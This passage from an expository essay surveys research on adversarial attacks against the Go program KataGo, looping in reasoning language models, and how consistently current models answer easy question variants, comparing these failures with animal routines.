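From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was more of the same practice. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a retrained ring attack still won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, though only 27 per cent at 65,536. Another ring attack won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

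The team also found a different weakness, which they exploited with what they called the gift attack. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating a position then stopped it from capturing one back. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but was less effective against larger searches.

For the second repair, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary, which trained after it, won 42 per cent of games even at 65,536 visits. Another new adversary won 81 per cent at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the repaired KataGo.

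The third repair changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small patches, and Wu had suggested that a method learned on small patches might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A ring attack still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design is not the sole cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

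Search helped much more after some repairs. The new adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and more training did not raise that figure much. The original KataGo still lost most games to its adversary at ten million visits. Better judgement seems to make each extra visit more useful, although the comparison is inexact because the adversaries were different.

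The newest KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not describe the program today. KataGo remains strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he began with a two-stone advantage and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He won the second game by protecting his early lead, so the match provides little evidence about whether the ring attack still works.

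### Language models that repeat themselves

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and each choice depends on the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which is another way to use extra computation before choosing. Sometimes the working gets stuck repeating the same passage.

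In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several freely available models problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) looped in 76 per cent of answers, and a model from the same family with 32 billion looped in 37 per cent. Another small model looped in 30 per cent, while the larger "teacher" model whose answers it had learned from looped in 4 per cent. The small model looped in 51 per cent of its answers to hard problems and 13 per cent of its answers to easy ones.

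Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning, because a perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher. To study how such errors cause loops, they trained small networks to find a path from a start, through a junction with five exits, to a goal. In the training examples, the correct step forward occurred 70 per cent of the time and a return to the start 30 per cent.

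If the network cannot tell which exit is right, it divides the 0.7 among five exits. Each gets 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back. At temperature zero it therefore goes back, reaches the junction again and makes the same choice. The trained network often did this, and it reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of tests, although guessing an exit would have succeeded in 20 per cent.

A higher temperature reduces this looping, but the network still can't identify the right exit. When the training examples also explored wrong exits, the network took an average of 67 steps at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Randomness gets a model out of a loop much as straying gets an ant out of a mill, but it also has a drawback.

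In a second experiment, the network learned from examples in which all five exits were tried equally often. It learned this almost correctly, but its slight preferences persisted from one visit to the next, so at temperature zero it kept choosing the same exits. It reached the goal in 44 per cent of tests at temperature zero and in about 99 per cent with some randomness. When the examples instead favoured exits not yet tried, the loops disappeared even at temperature zero.

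Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected networks after a reader, Taehyun Kim, pointed out a technical mistake in these small-network experiments. This changed some details but not the main conclusions, and the mistake did not affect the tests on the mathematics problems.

Once a loop has begun, each repetition can make the next more likely. *LoopGuard* (2026) also describes such loops as self-reinforcing and hard to escape. Ant mills are similar in structure, since positive feedback sustains them too. One difference is that a pheromone trail fades unless ants renew it, whereas repeated text stays in the model's input.

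One of the mathematics answers is a closer parallel to the wasp's routine. The model repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Like the wasp, it kept returning to the situation that had triggered the faulty step. But Wooldridge's comparison of the wasp with a set of subroutines does not explain this failure well, because his wasp has no record of earlier rounds and the model has a complete one. So a wasp that remembered past failures might still repeat her routine, unless the memory also led her to try something else, as the small network did once its training examples favoured untried exits.

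Researchers still disagree about what causes these loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces many of them to points where the reasoning reaches an impasse, often after a phrase that reflects on the earlier working. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts two kinds of explanation: repetition in the training text and copying mechanisms inside the trained network. It argues that a fair comparison needs many independently trained models, which earlier studies lacked.

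Looping also varies between models. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that it is especially visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own computers, and in models compressed to save memory. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), 46 per cent of one model's answers repeated a run of eight units of text, compared with 6 and 13 per cent for two others. But when only loops and whole repeated sentences were counted, the first model's rate was 4 to 6 per cent.

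Attempts to suppress repetition can damage other abilities. One common method penalises tokens the model has already used, making them less probable. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". Further training can work better. In *One Byte, One Token*, it cut one model's share of faulty answers from 11.9 to 0.2 per cent. It also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 97.7 to 80.7 per cent, but another stage of training raised the score to 92.7.

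### How consistently current models answer easy questions

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail so obviously. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A model stuck in an endless loop would reach its length limit, which the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, never did in 3,264 answers. Because the tasks were short, this result does not rule out loops in long ones.

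The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and 92.4 per cent when it had to answer correctly sixteen times in a row. If its errors had been independent, the second score would have been about 70 per cent, so its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

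Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency score from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones. Across all the models, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading an image. This resembles the Go result, because further steps do little good if they build on a faulty first reading.

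In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. This is also similar in structure to the animal cases, since a cue that usually goes with a certain answer triggers that answer where it no longer fits.

Most of the other inconsistency differs from the wasp's. The wasp fails predictably when someone moves her prey, but when one of the top twelve models made any error in a set, it usually failed on only one of the four variants. Different models tended to fail on the same variant, though, so some of these errors may have a common trigger that nobody has identified.

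Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the scores do not show how often current models fail on everyday questions. People working without tools answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly on one try, a lower share than the best models achieved on the full set. Nobody tested whether people would be right every time across repeats and variants. Anyone arguing from brittleness would need that comparison before using the models' lapses to distinguish them from people.
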